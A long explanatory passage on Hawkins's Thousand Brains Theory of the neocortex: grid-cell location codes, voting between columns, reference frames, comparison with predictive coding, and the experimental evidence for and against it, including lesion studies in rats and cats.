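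In their 2019 papers, Hawkins's group proposed that every column in the neocortex contains cells similar to grid cells, which help animals navigate. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus that lies outside the neocortex proper. As a rat crosses a room, each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. The cells keep track of the rat's position in the dark, so they must be using its own movements, a process called path integration. Hawkins's group proposed that the similar cells in each column track a fingertip moving over a cup in the same way. Their main reason for choosing grid cells is that the mechanism is complicated, so evolution seems more likely to have reused it than to have produced another that does the same job.

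One grid cell can't identify a place, because it fires in many places. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and all the cells in a module have the same spacing between the places where they fire. Several modules with different spacings can identify a place together. In a simplified example, the positions along a straight edge are numbered from 0 to 59, and three modules repeat every 3, 4 and 5 steps. The table shows which cell is active in each module at three of the positions.

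| Position | Module of 3 cells | Module of 4 cells | Module of 5 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 22 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The first module responds the same way at all of these positions, and the first two together still give the same combination at 10 and 22. All three together give a different combination at each of the 60 positions, using only 12 cells. A fourth module with 7 cells would raise the number of positions to 420, because each new module multiplies the total.

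Updating the code after a movement is simple. If the finger starts at position 7 and moves three steps right, each module adds three, wrapping round when it reaches its end. The combination (1, 3, 2) becomes (1, 2, 0), which is the code for position 10. This works even if the finger has never been at position 10 before.

Real grid modules cover two dimensions and differ in orientation as well as spacing. *Locations in the Neocortex* (Lewis, Purdy and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ten modules that can each represent 25 positions. Together they have 25¹⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion, which is enough for every object to have its own set of location codes. When a column senses a new object, each module starts from a random position, so the code for a spot on a mug will almost certainly differ from the code for the same spot on a glass. A column that has found the right location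 code has therefore also identified the object.

### One column, three touches

In the theory, a column goes through the same cycle each time its sensor moves:

1. A signal about the movement, such as an efference copy, reaches layer 6a and shifts the activity in every grid module to the new location.
2. The new location primes the cells in layer 4 that represent the feature the column has learned to expect there.
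3. The actual feature arrives from the sensor. Primed cells that match it fire first and inhibit the others. If no primed cell matches, every cell that responds to that feature fires.
4. Layer 4 signals back to layer 6a, which keeps only the locations that fit the feature.

Activity in layers 4 and 6a changes with each touch. Layer 3 combines the results into a pattern that represents the whole object and stays the same while the finger remains on it.

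Suppose a column has learned three points on each of three objects.

| Object | At the top | 5 cm below the top | 5 cm below and 3 cm to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | lip | smooth wall | handle |
| Glass | lip | smooth wall | smooth wall |
| Jar | lip | seam | smooth wall |

A finger touches one of three familiar objects in the dark and feels a lip. The column has no location yet, so it has made no prediction, and all the layer 4 cells that have learned to respond to a lip fire. These cells activate three locations in layer 6a, one on each object, and layer 3 represents all three objects at once.

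The finger moves down 5 cm. Layer 6a shifts all three locations by that amount. Layer 4 then predicts a smooth wall if the object is the mug or the glass, and a seam if it is the jar. The finger feels a smooth wall, which eliminates the jar.

The finger then moves 3 cm to the right. The column predicts a handle for one of the two remaining locations and a smooth wall for the other. The finger feels a handle, so only the mug is left. If the finger returns to where it began, the column predicts a lip. It could make the same prediction if the finger returned by a new route, because the column has learned where the features are rather than the order in which the finger felt them.

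Lewis and colleagues point out that the location layer functions much like a forward model in motor control. The fruit fly's compass also combines movement with learned landmarks, but it tracks only the fly's heading, whereas a column is supposed to track locations on hundreds of objects.

Lewis and colleagues tested the circuit in a simulation with 100 objects, each made of ten features at random points on a small grid. Every object's features came from the same pool of ten, so a program that recorded only the features and not their locations often couldn't tell the objects apart. With 1,600 cells in each module, the circuit needed three or four touches for most objects, almost as few as a program that checked every stored object. With 729 cells in each module, it often failed to settle on an object however many touches it made.

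It failed because it had to keep too many candidates active at once. Ten modules can represent trillions of locations, but representing more than one at a time risks confusing them. After the first touch in the mug example, each module has to hold three locations and shift them all together, and with hundreds of objects it may have to hold dozens. Neuroscientists don't usually attribute this ability to grid cells. In a leading model of how grid cells work, several simultaneous locations merge into one. Lewis and colleagues leave open how real neurons could keep them separate.

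### Voting between columns

A person who grasps a mug with the whole hand usually recognises it at once. Hawkins's group explains this by voting. When several columns learn the same object at the same time, connections form between the layer 3 cells that represent it in each column. Later, if the input from one fingertip matches both the mug and the glass, and the input from another matches both the mug and the jar, these connections favour the mug because it is the only object that matches both inputs. In one example from the group's 2017 simulations, a single column needed 11 touches to recognise an object, while three columns needed four.

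The columns vote on objects rather than features because the identity of a mug predicts what a fingertip will feel, whereas a curved line in the field of view doesn't. Vision and touch can therefore help each other even in the regions where their signals first enter the neocortex. However, the columns in these simulations exchange only the object's identity, so this form of voting wastes some information, such as the distance between a finger on the mug's lip and another on its handle.

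Hawkins and colleagues propose that the brain has hundreds, and probably thousands, of models of a cup rather than a single central one, which gives the Thousand Brains Theory its name. Each model is in a different column and is built from the input of a different patch of skin or retina, and a person perceives the cup that the columns agree on. Hawkins explained the theory to general readers in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), which estimates that a human neocortex has about 150,000 columns.

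### Turning the object round

In the 2019 model, a column could recognise an object only in the orientation it had learned. If the mug is upside down, moving the finger down brings it closer to the lip instead of farther away. Roux and van den Heever (2022), in *Orientation Invariant Sensorimotor Object Recognition Using Cortical Grid Cells*, extended the model by adding orientation-selective cells to each column.

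Hawkins, Niels Leadholm and Viviane Clay took a different approach in the extended theory, *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, which they posted in July 2025 and revised in August 2026. They start from the observation that people can still read easily with their head tilted by 20 degrees, even though the letters now fall on the retina at an angle. Their eyes also have to move diagonally relative to the head to follow the line. They conclude that the brain converts both the features and the movements from the sensor's orientation to the object's. It must also convert in the opposite direction when a column sends out a motor command.

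In Hawkins's theory, the conversion of incoming signals happens in the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the neocortex. In a patch of retina with one cell in the middle and six around it, for example, a vertical line excites the top, middle and bottom cells. If the head tilts by 60 degrees, the line excites the middle cell and a different pair. In the usual account, each relay cell in the thalamus passes on the signal from one retinal cell, so the pattern that reaches the cortical column would change. In Hawkins's theory, each relay cell has connections from several retinal cells and passes on the signal from one at a time. Signals from layer 6b of the column, which represents the object's orientation, select which one. When the head tilts, the selection shifts by one place round the ring, and the column receives the same vertical line as before. Outgoing commands don't pass through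 the thalamus on their way to the motor centres, so the theory places the reverse conversion in layer 5.

This is one of the more speculative parts of the theory. It requires some switch that turns off all but one of a relay cell's main inputs, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that neurons don't normally behave this way.

### Objects made of other objects

Most objects consist of other objects. A bicycle has wheels, and a mug may have a logo. Someone who already knows the mug and the logo needs only a few glances to learn the combination, so the brain evidently links the two existing models instead of relearning both.

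The 2019 framework explained this with "displacement cells", a new type of neuron that the group predicted in layer 5. These cells would store a single offset between the logo's reference frame and the mug's, which would place the whole logo. The extended theory no longer relies on a single fixed relation, because a logo that bends in the middle has no one position, orientation and size relative to the mug.

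In the new proposal, the brain learns the relation between the logo and the mug point by point. Two columns in different regions receive input from the same spot, and the lower one represents the logo while the higher one represents the mug. Layer 3 of the lower column sends the logo's identity to the higher column, which stores it as a feature at its current location on the mug. Layer 6a of the higher column sends back a signal that the lower column links to its own location on the logo. After this has happened at several points, the higher column can predict which part of the logo the lower one should find at each place, even where the logo bends. The thalamus would calculate the angle between the two objects, but Hawkins and colleagues can't yet explain in detail how. The August 2026 revision still lists learning compositional objects among the ideas that no one has tested in a computer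 model.

Each column can also change what it represents from moment to moment. While a person looks at a dog, the higher column may represent the dog and the lower one its head. A moment later, the higher column may represent the head and the lower one an eye. Two regions can therefore represent many levels of structure as attention shifts.

Hawkins and colleagues think that every region of the neocortex represents whole objects. In the standard view of the visual system, the first region detects edges, later regions combine them into shapes, and only the last ones represent whole objects. However, higher regions receive some input directly from the thalamus as well as from lower regions, every region sends signals to motor centres, and many connections link regions that have no clear hierarchical order. Hawkins and colleagues call this arrangement a heterarchy. It still contains hierarchical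 links, which relate parts to wholes, but the regions also work in parallel.

### From cups to concepts

Hawkins and colleagues extend the theory to all of thought. Because the anatomy is so similar across the neocortex, they consider it highly likely that language and mathematics use the same circuit as touch. A column's input could be a word or an equation that another region has already recognised, instead of a signal from a sense organ. A verb or a mathematical operation can take the place of a physical movement, since it can also lead from one location to another. They describe thinking as movement through "location spaces". A person who is stuck on an equation may be using the wrong operation for the space, much as a column would fail to learn a cup if it received images from the eye and movements from a finger.

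Some concepts are easy to represent as locations connected by movements. The months form a ring, and "three months later" is a movement that leads from November to February just as reliably as from March to June. Family trees also work, because "mother of" can be applied repeatedly. The locations and movements are much less clear for a concept such as fairness. Path integration requires a movement to have the same effect wherever it starts, and the relations between many words aren't that consistent.

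The argument from anatomy is also indirect. Similar wiring makes a shared method plausible, but it doesn't show that the method uses locations and movements. Hawkins and colleagues concede they are a long way from explaining the details of thought, and they offer no worked-out circuit for language like the one for touch.

### The old brain and the new brain

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins divides the brain into two parts. The "old brain", everything outside the neocortex, regulates the body, controls basic behaviours and produces emotions and drives. The "new brain" is the neocortex, which learns a model of the world and influences behaviour largely by sending signals to older motor centres. The two can conflict, as when a person flinches at a spider they know is harmless. On this account, the neocortex is like a map, which shows how to reach a town but doesn't supply a reason to go there.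 Hawkins infers that engineers could copy the part that learns without copying the drives.

The division usefully distinguishes modelling the world from wanting things, but it is much too sharp as a claim about which parts of the brain hold knowledge. In his MIT talk, Hawkins called the neocortex "the only structure that knows things", but goldfish learn where places are without one. His own theory also creates a difficulty for this claim, because it derives the column's circuit from grid cells and place cells, which already learned maps of the surroundings in an older part of the brain.

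The labels can also mislead about evolution. The neocortex is a modified part of the pallium, which other vertebrates also have, rather than an addition to a finished brain. Hawkins could more defensibly claim that the older structures learn models of a few things, such as places and the body's own movements, and that the neocortex made this kind of learning general.

### Rao's theory and predictive coding

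Rao, like Hawkins, thinks that every part of the neocortex combines sensation with movement. He too starts from Mountcastle's proposal and the fact that even visual and auditory areas send signals to motor centres. In his theory, active predictive coding, each area of the neocortex learns both a forward model and a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action from the current state. The forward model receives an efference copy of the chosen action. Higher areas change the functions that lower areas compute. For example, a higher area that represents the goal of getting to the kitchen could make a lower area choose the turns that lead there. Both theories allow for abstract actions, such as moving to the maternal grandmother in a family tree.

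Hawkins requires every column to have an explicit reference frame, which should allow the column to learn an object from a few touches. Rao's "state" can be a location or anything else that helps the network to predict. Rao also keeps the regions in a hierarchy, and Hawkins and colleagues list Rao's theory among those that emphasise hierarchy. Evidence that all regions respond to movement fits both theories, but finding separate location signals in columns throughout the neocortex would favour Hawkins's.

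Rao's theory grew out of standard predictive coding, which he and Dana Ballard proposed in 1999. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) describes how predictive coding works. Each area predicts the activity of the area below and sends the prediction down, and the lower area sends back only the difference between the prediction and its actual activity. If the higher area predicts an activity of 8 and the actual activity is 10, the lower area sends up a signal of 2. The higher area uses this error to correct its current estimate quickly and, more slowly, to adjust its connections to improve future predictions. In Hawkins's theory, by contrast, the lower column sends up the identity of a whole object.

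The original version of predictive coding also left out movement, as Rao has said. Brette (2026), in *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation*, argues that the word "prediction" is misleading here, because the higher area's signal cancels the input that is arriving and need not concern the future. In the finger example, Hawkins's column predicts a handle before the finger gets there, because the movement has already updated the column's location signal. A network that only explains its current input has no basis for predicting a handle until the finger touches it.

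Hawkins's theory is harder to distinguish from standard predictive coding in recordings of how neurons respond to unexpected input. In standard predictive coding, such input produces a large error signal. In Hawkins's model, it makes every cell in the matching minicolumns fire instead of one in each. Under both theories, activity should increase when a prediction fails, so finding that increase in the neocortex is not in itself evidence for reference frames.

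## Do recordings and anatomy support the theory?

Hawkins's theory requires the areas of the neocortex to be similar enough to use one method, and the column to be a meaningful unit. It also requires signals about movement to reach every area, even the sensory ones, and each column to track a location on an object. Experimenters can test these claims separately, and so far they have found much better evidence for the movement signals than for the claim that columns track locations.

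### How similar are the areas?

In the best-known rerouting experiments, Mriganka Sur's group operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the auditory part of the thalamus, which then passed visual signals to the auditory cortex. In 2000 the group reported that neurons there were about as selective for the angle of a line as neurons in normal visual cortex. Neighbouring neurons tended to prefer similar angles, although the map was less orderly. In another study that year, the group rewired one hemisphere and trained ferrets to go to one side for a light and the other for a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, the ferrets responded as they did to other lights. They could also tell striped patterns apart through the rewired pathway, but needed coarser stripes than normal.

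Similar changes occur in people. The visual cortex is active when people who lost their sight early in life read Braille, and in 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues showed that it helps them read. Magnetic pulses over this area caused blind readers to make mistakes but did not impair touch in sighted people.

These results show that an area's input strongly influences what the area does. They are weaker evidence that all areas work by the same method. In 2023 Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed the classic cases, including the ferrets, and argued that changed input brings out abilities an area already had instead of giving it a new function.

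Anatomists have also found both similarities and differences between areas of the neocortex. In 1980 Rockel, Hiorns and Powell counted the neurons in a narrow strip running through its full depth. They found about 110 in almost every area of several species, but about two and a half times as many in the primary visual cortex of primates. Later counts found more variation. Layer 4 also varies in thickness. It is thick in the primary visual cortex of primates, while the motor cortex has so little that textbooks long described it as having none. This matters because Hawkins's model represents sensed features in layer 4. In his favour, researchers reported in 2014 that the mouse motor cortex does have a thin layer of cells wired like layer 4.

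The evidence from gene activity is also mixed. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared nearly 24,000 cells from the visual cortex and a frontal motor area of mice. The two areas shared most types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron occurred in only one of them. Different cells could still carry out the same computation, so this does not refute Mountcastle's proposal. But the proposal requires a circuit that researchers can identify in every area, and Douglas and Martin (2007) wrote that such a circuit had proved hard to find, although partial drafts of it existed.

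### Is the column a real unit?

Mountcastle based the idea of the column on recordings from the 1950s. When he pushed an electrode straight down through a cat's somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, successive neurons responded to the same patch of skin and the same kind of contact, either light touch or pressure. When the electrode went in at a slant, the kind of contact they responded to changed more often. *Columnar connectome*, a review of later work, reports that researchers have since seen similar columnar responses with several methods, including optical imaging and brain scans.

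In 2005 Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams published a review that called the column "a structure without a function". Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, group the difficulties into three problems that have persisted through seven decades of research:

- Responses can change abruptly about every half millimetre, but stained tissue shows no boundaries at those points.
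- Many areas are not columnar in this sense. The primary auditory cortex, for example, contains several maps that are often confined to particular layers.
- Columns vary between and within species without obvious consequences. Rats have neurons that are highly selective for the angle of a line but no columns of such neurons. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked ocular dominance columns, which separate the input from the two eyes.

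The variation among squirrel monkeys is useful because researchers can't easily remove columns to see what happens. *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* points out that mutations that disrupt columns often cause other wiring defects. Monkeys that see well without ocular dominance columns are good evidence that this kind of column isn't necessary for vision. They provide less evidence about Hawkins's columns, which he defines by the patch of skin or retina that their neurons share.

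The wiring is a more direct problem for the theory. Da Costa and Martin (2010), in *Whose cortical column would that be?*, filled single neurons in the cat's visual cortex with a dye-like tracer and mapped their outgoing connections. A typical neuron in layers 2 and 3 had a cluster of connections about 600 micrometres wide around it. The preferred angles of neurons within that distance can cover the full 180 degrees, so the neuron contacts cells that respond best to lines at right angles to its own preferred angle. The clusters also varied in width between types of neuron, so they do not mark out a column of one fixed size.

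Da Costa and Martin suggest replacing the column with a "canonical microcircuit", a pattern of connections, with no fixed edges, between types of excitatory and inhibitory neuron. Horton and Adams doubt that there is a common unit and recommend describing the circuits of each area separately. Haueis and Margulies consider it an open question whether the canonical microcircuit is the same in all mammals.

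Subutai Ahmad of Numenta answered Horton and Adams in a summary that a colleague posted to the forum thread *The Cortical Column*. He wrote that Numenta's earlier theory used "column" only for the minicolumn, and that larger columns probably arise through learning and can vary freely. He also wrote that the theory treated the whole cell layer, not the minicolumn, as the unit of computation, and therefore needed dense connections across minicolumns.

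This is a reasonable defence of the sequence model, but it doesn't apply to the Thousand Brains Theory, which does treat the larger column as a unit that learns its own models. Hawkins's theory can allow for columns without sharp boundaries, but a single neuron's connections can spread across the full width of one of his columns, so neighbouring columns must exchange a lot of information besides their votes on an object's identity. Nobody has shown that a patch of cortex this size can maintain its own model while its neighbours are active.

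AI researchers can sometimes use the idea even if its anatomical claims are wrong. In *The Generalist Brain Module*, Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025) acknowledge that the similarity of columns is disputed, but they review artificial networks built from repeated modules because such networks may be efficient and adaptable. The success of these networks would not show that the brain is built that way.

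### Mice that run while the scenery stops

Most of the evidence for movement-based prediction in sensory cortex comes from mice in virtual reality. In experiments by Georg Keller's group in Basel, a mouse runs on a ball or treadmill with its head fixed, and its running moves the scenery on a screen. At random moments the scenery halts for a second while the mouse keeps running. Some neurons in the primary visual cortex, or V1, respond strongly to the halt. Keller interprets this "mismatch response" as a prediction error, because the mouse sees less motion than its running should produce.

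Muzzu and Saleem (2021), in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, tested a simpler explanation. They showed mice a pattern of stripes that drifted at a constant speed however the animals ran, and on a quarter of the trials they stopped the stripes for a second. Of 1,019 recorded units, most of them probably single neurons, 60% responded reliably to the stop. Running made the responses larger. If the responses depended on a prediction based on running, they should be strongest when the stripes move from front to back, as the world does when a mouse runs forward, but they were about equally strong for all eight directions of drift. Neurons that fired more at the stop tended to respond most strongly to still or slow-moving stripes.

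The standard used in earlier studies would have counted 13% of these neurons as mismatch neurons, although the mice had never controlled the stripes. That standard compares a neuron's response when a running mouse controls the scenery with its response when a stationary mouse watches a replay. For example, a hypothetical neuron that prefers still stripes might add 4 spikes per second when moving stripes stop if the mouse is stationary, and 8 if it is running. The difference of 4 would look like a prediction error. If the mouse also ran during the replay, the neuron would add 8 in both conditions and the difference would disappear.

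Keller's group replied with recordings that compared these conditions directly, and concluded that the effect of running can't explain the mismatch responses. Muzzu and Saleem answered in *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex* (2023) that the new results reinforced many of their own and that the field needs a stricter definition. Some mismatch responses may still be true prediction errors, but a response to halted scenery is not enough to identify one.

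A 2017 study by Keller's group gives better evidence, because the researchers changed what the mice had to predict. They recorded from nerve fibres that run to V1 from a frontal region involved in movement. As mice learned to steer through a virtual world, the fibres' activity came to follow the animals' movements and the resulting visual motion. The researchers then trained mice in a world with left and right swapped. The relation between the fibres' activity and the animals' movements reversed to match what the mice would now see. If the fibres had carried only a copy of the motor command, this relation would not have changed.

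*Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry* adds that about 30% of the fibres became active up to a second before the mouse began to run, and that their activity fell in darkness. The fibres mainly contact cells in layers 2/3 and 6. Hawkins and colleagues cite the input to layer 6 as support for their theory, because they expect movement to update a column's location there. But the fibres appear to carry a prediction of visual motion that another region has already computed. This fits a hierarchy like Rao's at least as well as a theory in which each column makes its own predictions.

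People may have similar signals. *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects* (Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller, 2026) reports mismatch responses in electrical recordings from the scalp, but such recordings can't show which layer or column produced the responses. Not every area responds to every mismatch. In *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex*, halting the scenery produced no measurable response across the neurons recorded in the upper layers of the auditory cortex. Hawkins could accept this, since we wouldn't expect a column that receives sound to predict moving scenery.

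Another test in mouse V1 examined which layers send each other predictions and errors. Using light to activate neurons in layers 5 and 6 excited the upper-layer neurons that respond to unexpected motion and inhibited those that respond to missing motion, as a common hierarchical version of predictive coding requires. But activating the upper-layer neurons had effects on layer 5 that contradicted that version. A non-hierarchical alternative fit the second result but not the first. The light activated whole groups of neurons at once, which may have hidden finer connections, but the results are still a reason not to treat any standard diagram of cortical prediction as established. They don't favour Hawkins's theory either, because the experiment didn't test locations on objects.

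### Expectation across the brain

The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration whose members all run the same experiment, has looked for expectations far beyond the visual cortex. Mice turned a wheel to show whether a striped patch had appeared on the left or the right. For a block of trials the patch appeared on one side 80% of the time, then the favoured side switched without warning. In 2025 Charles Findling and colleagues reported that the mice learned to use these odds to improve their choices. The researchers could read a mouse's expectation from neural activity in at least 20 to 30% of the brain regions they examined.

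The mice's expectations appeared in regions including V1, motor cortex and frontal areas, so they are not confined to the top of a hierarchy. They also appeared in the part of the thalamus that relays vision and in a movement-related region of the hindbrain, so expectation is common in the neocortex but not unique to it. The mice expected a patch on one side because of recent trials, and the task did not require them to track a sensor across an object.

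A study by Jacob Westerberg and colleagues challenges standard predictive coding more directly. The team recorded from monkeys and mice, with the mouse recordings made through OpenScope, an Allen Institute programme that runs experiments proposed by outside scientists. The animals saw gratings in groups of four. Usually the first three were the same and the fourth was different, so with practice the animals could expect the change. On rare trials all four were the same, so the repetition was unexpected.

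This design separates a change in the stimulus from a broken expectation. Neurons in the early visual areas responded strongly when the fourth grating changed, even though the change was predictable. Neurons respond less to a stimulus after several repetitions but can still respond strongly to a different one, which is enough to explain this result. The unexpected repetition mainly affected higher areas, and neurons in the early areas showed little sign of detecting it. In standard predictive coding, errors should instead arise in the early areas and travel upwards.

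This result is also somewhat hard to reconcile with Hawkins's sequence model, which predicts a burst of activity in every area after a surprise. He could answer that gratings are too simple and that the animals were only watching. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a general error signal in early vision than against predictions that depend on movement.

### Grid cells outside the entorhinal cortex

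Evidence for reference frames has to show that neurons represent locations, and researchers have mostly looked for cells that resemble grid cells. In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues looked for a grid in people's knowledge of an abstract space. They taught volunteers to associate symbols with cartoon birds with different neck and leg lengths. Each bird corresponds to a point on a plane, with neck length on one axis and leg length on the other, so a bird that changes shape moves across the plane in some direction.

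Grid cells fire in a triangular pattern, so a population with the same orientation should respond differently to movement along the pattern's axes than to movement between them. The axes are 60 degrees apart, so if the signal is strongest when the bird changes in the 10-degree direction, it should peak again at 70, 130 and so on. The researchers found this sixfold rhythm in brain scans of the entorhinal cortex and several other regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex.

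This supports Hawkins's idea that people can treat concepts as places, but only weakly supports his account of columns. A scanner measures changes in blood oxygen across many thousands of neurons at a time, so it can't show whether individual cells fire in a grid or which layer they are in. The signal in the prefrontal cortex might also depend on input from the entorhinal cortex, which would make it a copy of one central map rather than a map that each column builds.

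*A novel somatosensory spatial navigation system outside the hippocampal formation* (Long and Zhang, 2021) describes single-neuron recordings from electrodes implanted in the somatosensory cortex of eight rats, mainly in layers 4 to 6, as the rats searched for food in a box. Of 2,025 cells, 195 fired in particular places and 72 (3.55%) met the criterion for grid cells, which was a score higher than 99% of those obtained from shuffled data. About 20 cells would meet that criterion by chance, roughly 50 fewer than were found.

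Grid patterns also kept their regular structure in a larger box, and trimming the whiskers of two additional rats did not eliminate the patterns. Moving a card on the wall by 90 degrees rotated the places where some place cells fired. Long and Zhang describe the grid cells as less common and somewhat noisier than the other spatial cells they found in the same area.

Numenta's group had predicted grid-like cells throughout the neocortex two years earlier, so the discovery counts in the theory's favour. But these cells represented where the rat was in the box, whereas the theory says a column for touch should represent where a patch of skin is on an object. A supporter could reply that the floor is the object under the rat's feet. To test this, an experimenter would have to let the rat explore an object while its body stayed in one place. The cells' responses may also partly reflect posture,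 since a rat holds its body differently beside a wall than in the open. Running speed didn't explain the place cells' firing, since it was about the same inside and outside their preferred places, but this doesn't rule out posture.

Other researchers have not fully accepted the finding. *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* calls this and related work on the rat's visual cortex preliminary, and asks for controls that vary what the animal sees and touches. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* states that nobody has recorded grid cells outside the entorhinal cortex in rodents, which conflicts with Long and Zhang's report. Independent laboratories need to repeat the recordings.

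Hawkins and colleagues give most weight to a 2025 brain-imaging study by Yu and colleagues. People learned the positions of coloured circles within a larger object, and a grid-like signal in the parietal cortex represented how the circles were arranged. This is closer to what the theory predicts, because the reference frame belonged to the object. Hawkins and colleagues write that the learned arrangement let people generalise rapidly. However, the study's title says that the grid-like code "lags rapid behavioral transfer", which suggests that people applied what they had learned before the code reflected it. If so, the signal can't have made the first rapid transfer possible.

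### What the authors concede

In an appendix to the August 2026 revision, Hawkins and colleagues state that there is "no conclusive evidence" of object-centred reference frames in all columns, or of grid cells in layer 6 that provide them. They give several reasons why the evidence is hard to obtain. The animal must be awake and moving its sensors over objects it already knows well, because the neocortex learns slowly. The objects must be reasonably complex, and the gratings used in most vision studies are too simple. Researchers also have to record many neurons at once in the deep layers, which are difficult to reach with optical methods.

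Grid cells also pose problems for the theory. Researchers usually need minutes of recording to identify one, while an animal may handle an object for only a few seconds. Many objects would also need a three-dimensional reference frame, and cells that represent three-dimensional space don't fire in the familiar triangular pattern.

These are sensible requirements for an experiment, but they also give supporters a reason to discount almost any negative result. If researchers find no grid, supporters can say that the object may have been too simple, the recording too short or the pattern too irregular to recognise. Hawkins and colleagues also state that a neocortex without grid-like cells would not disprove the theory's main claims, because columns could track locations in some other way. They would consider finding the cells strong support, so a positive result would strengthen the theory much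 more than a negative result would weaken it.

### Predictions that could fail

The extended theory makes other predictions that are easier to get wrong:

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| When an animal attends to part of a familiar object, a lower region represents the part while the next region represents the whole | The lower region represents only edges and textures, even in recordings from many neurons |
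| Feedback fibres form connections in layer 6 of a lower region only where both columns receive input from overlapping patches | Such connections are common between columns with separate inputs |
| Some V1 cells keep responding to the same edge of a familiar object when the object turns | The cells stop responding once the edge leaves their preferred angle on the retina |
| Most relay cells in the thalamus have several strong inputs and pass on one at a time | Most relay cells have a single strong input, or pass on several together |

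Some evidence already exists for and against these predictions. Researchers can identify complex objects from activity in V1, but most attribute this to feedback from higher areas. Hawkins and colleagues point to border-ownership cells, whose response to an edge depends on which side of it the object is on. They argue that these responses appear in V1 and V2 too quickly for feedback alone to explain them. But the responses indicate only which side of an edge belongs to an object, which is much less than a model of the whole object.

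The evidence cited for the turning object is a 1999 experiment in which some V1 neurons in monkeys kept their preferred angle when the researchers tilted the animal. That angle could have been fixed relative to gravity rather than to the object. In a later study, researchers turned the object itself, but they used squares, which look the same after a quarter turn. An asymmetrical object such as a mug would be a better test.

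They also point out that they deduced some anatomical details before finding them in the literature, such as relay cells with connections from several retinal cells. This is some evidence for the theory, but weaker than a new experiment would be, because anyone who searches a large literature for a particular connection has a fair chance of finding it. The theory also requires relay cells to switch between their inputs, which nobody has yet observed.

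If the predictions about the thalamus failed, Hawkins would have to propose that the change of orientation happens elsewhere, but he could keep the rest of the theory. To test the central claim, that every column tracks its sensor's location on an object, experimenters could train rats to explore a few objects with their whiskers in the dark while their bodies stayed still. Each object would have two identical ridges in different places. The theory predicts that layer 4 neurons will respond differently to the two ridges even when the whiskers touch them in the same way, and that layer 6 activity will change to represent the new location before the whiskers make contact.

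The theory's central claim would be very hard to defend if large recordings found neither effect in several sensory areas, and the same methods could detect known location signals elsewhere in the brain. If the effects appeared in only some areas, the claim about "every column" would be wrong, but a narrower theory about those areas could still be right. If the effects disappeared when experimenters silenced the entorhinal cortex, the columns would be relying on a shared map elsewhere.

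## What can mammals still do without their neocortex?

If the neocortex holds most of what a mammal knows about the world, a mammal without one should know very little. Researchers have tested this by removing the neocortex from cats, rats and other animals, and doctors have studied people who lost part of it or never developed it. Researchers usually call an animal without its cerebral cortex "decorticate", but in rat studies the word often means that the surgeon removed the neocortex and left most of the hippocampus.

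### Cats and rats that lose their cortex

In 1976 a team in Gothenburg described cats whose cerebral cortex they had removed on both sides soon after birth. The cats grew up to eat, drink and groom themselves adequately, and they used sight and touch to get around. The females mated and looked after kittens. Two of the cats also learned a visual discrimination in a T-shaped maze, the only one of these results that clearly required learning.

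Rats have provided most of the evidence. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) summarises work by Ian Whishaw and others on rats that lost their cortex at birth or in adulthood. After they recover, a casual observer could not tell them from normal rats in an ordinary cage, though an expert could by their posture and movement. They climb, swim, hang from bars, defend themselves and mate. Females that lost their cortex at birth can raise pups to maturity, though they mother them less well than normal rats do. Rats without a cortex also have trouble controlling the tongue and jaws, lose some skilled movements and do not hoard food. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, adds that they often do ordinary things at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

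Much of this behaviour is probably inherited, so its survival doesn't show that the rats can learn to predict anything. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes a learning experiment by David Oakley, who removed 98.8% of the neocortex from a group of rats and trained them to run through a two-choice apparatus for food. They needed no more trials than normal rats to complete the first stage, in which the two doors looked the same, so they had to learn where running led but not how to tell the doors apart. Rats without a neocortex also remain sensitive to time in lever-pressing tasks, though they perform worse than intact rats.

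Play is a harder case, because a wrestling rat has to respond to another rat's moves. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, removed the cortex from newborn rats and later tested them in pairs. Two decorticate rats pinned each other about half as often as two normal rats did, and for less time. But they invited play as readily as normal rats, and when a decorticate rat played with a normal one, the two didn't differ in how often each pinned the other. Removing only the parietal cortex, which in rats handles touch, reduced pinning by 65%. Numbing the skin of the back then eliminated it. Panksepp and colleagues think that the decorticate rats pinned each other less because they moved differently and were less sensitive to touch, and that their wish to play was essentially intact.

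The neocortex still affects how rats play. *The Function of Play in the Development of the Social Brain* (Pellis, Pellis and Bell, 2010) attributes the motivation to play and the basic movements to structures below the cortex. It attributes the changes in play that come with age and context to the cortex.

### Learning a skill and performing it

Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, removed a smaller area, the motor cortex, and tested a skill that rats could not have inherited. The rats had to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. With practice, each rat developed its own very regular routine of movements to fill the interval. On their first day back at the task after surgery, the rats performed their individual routines as they had before. Rats that lost the motor cortex before training never acquired such a routine.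 That comparison included 11 rats with lesions and 15 without, according to Ölveczky (2015), who led the research.

Damaged brains can reorganise, but the rats probably did not relearn the task by other means in the weeks after surgery, because they had no chance to practise and their old movements came back in detail. The skill must have been stored, at least in part, outside the motor cortex. Kawai and colleagues suggest that the motor cortex had been "tutoring" circuits below it.

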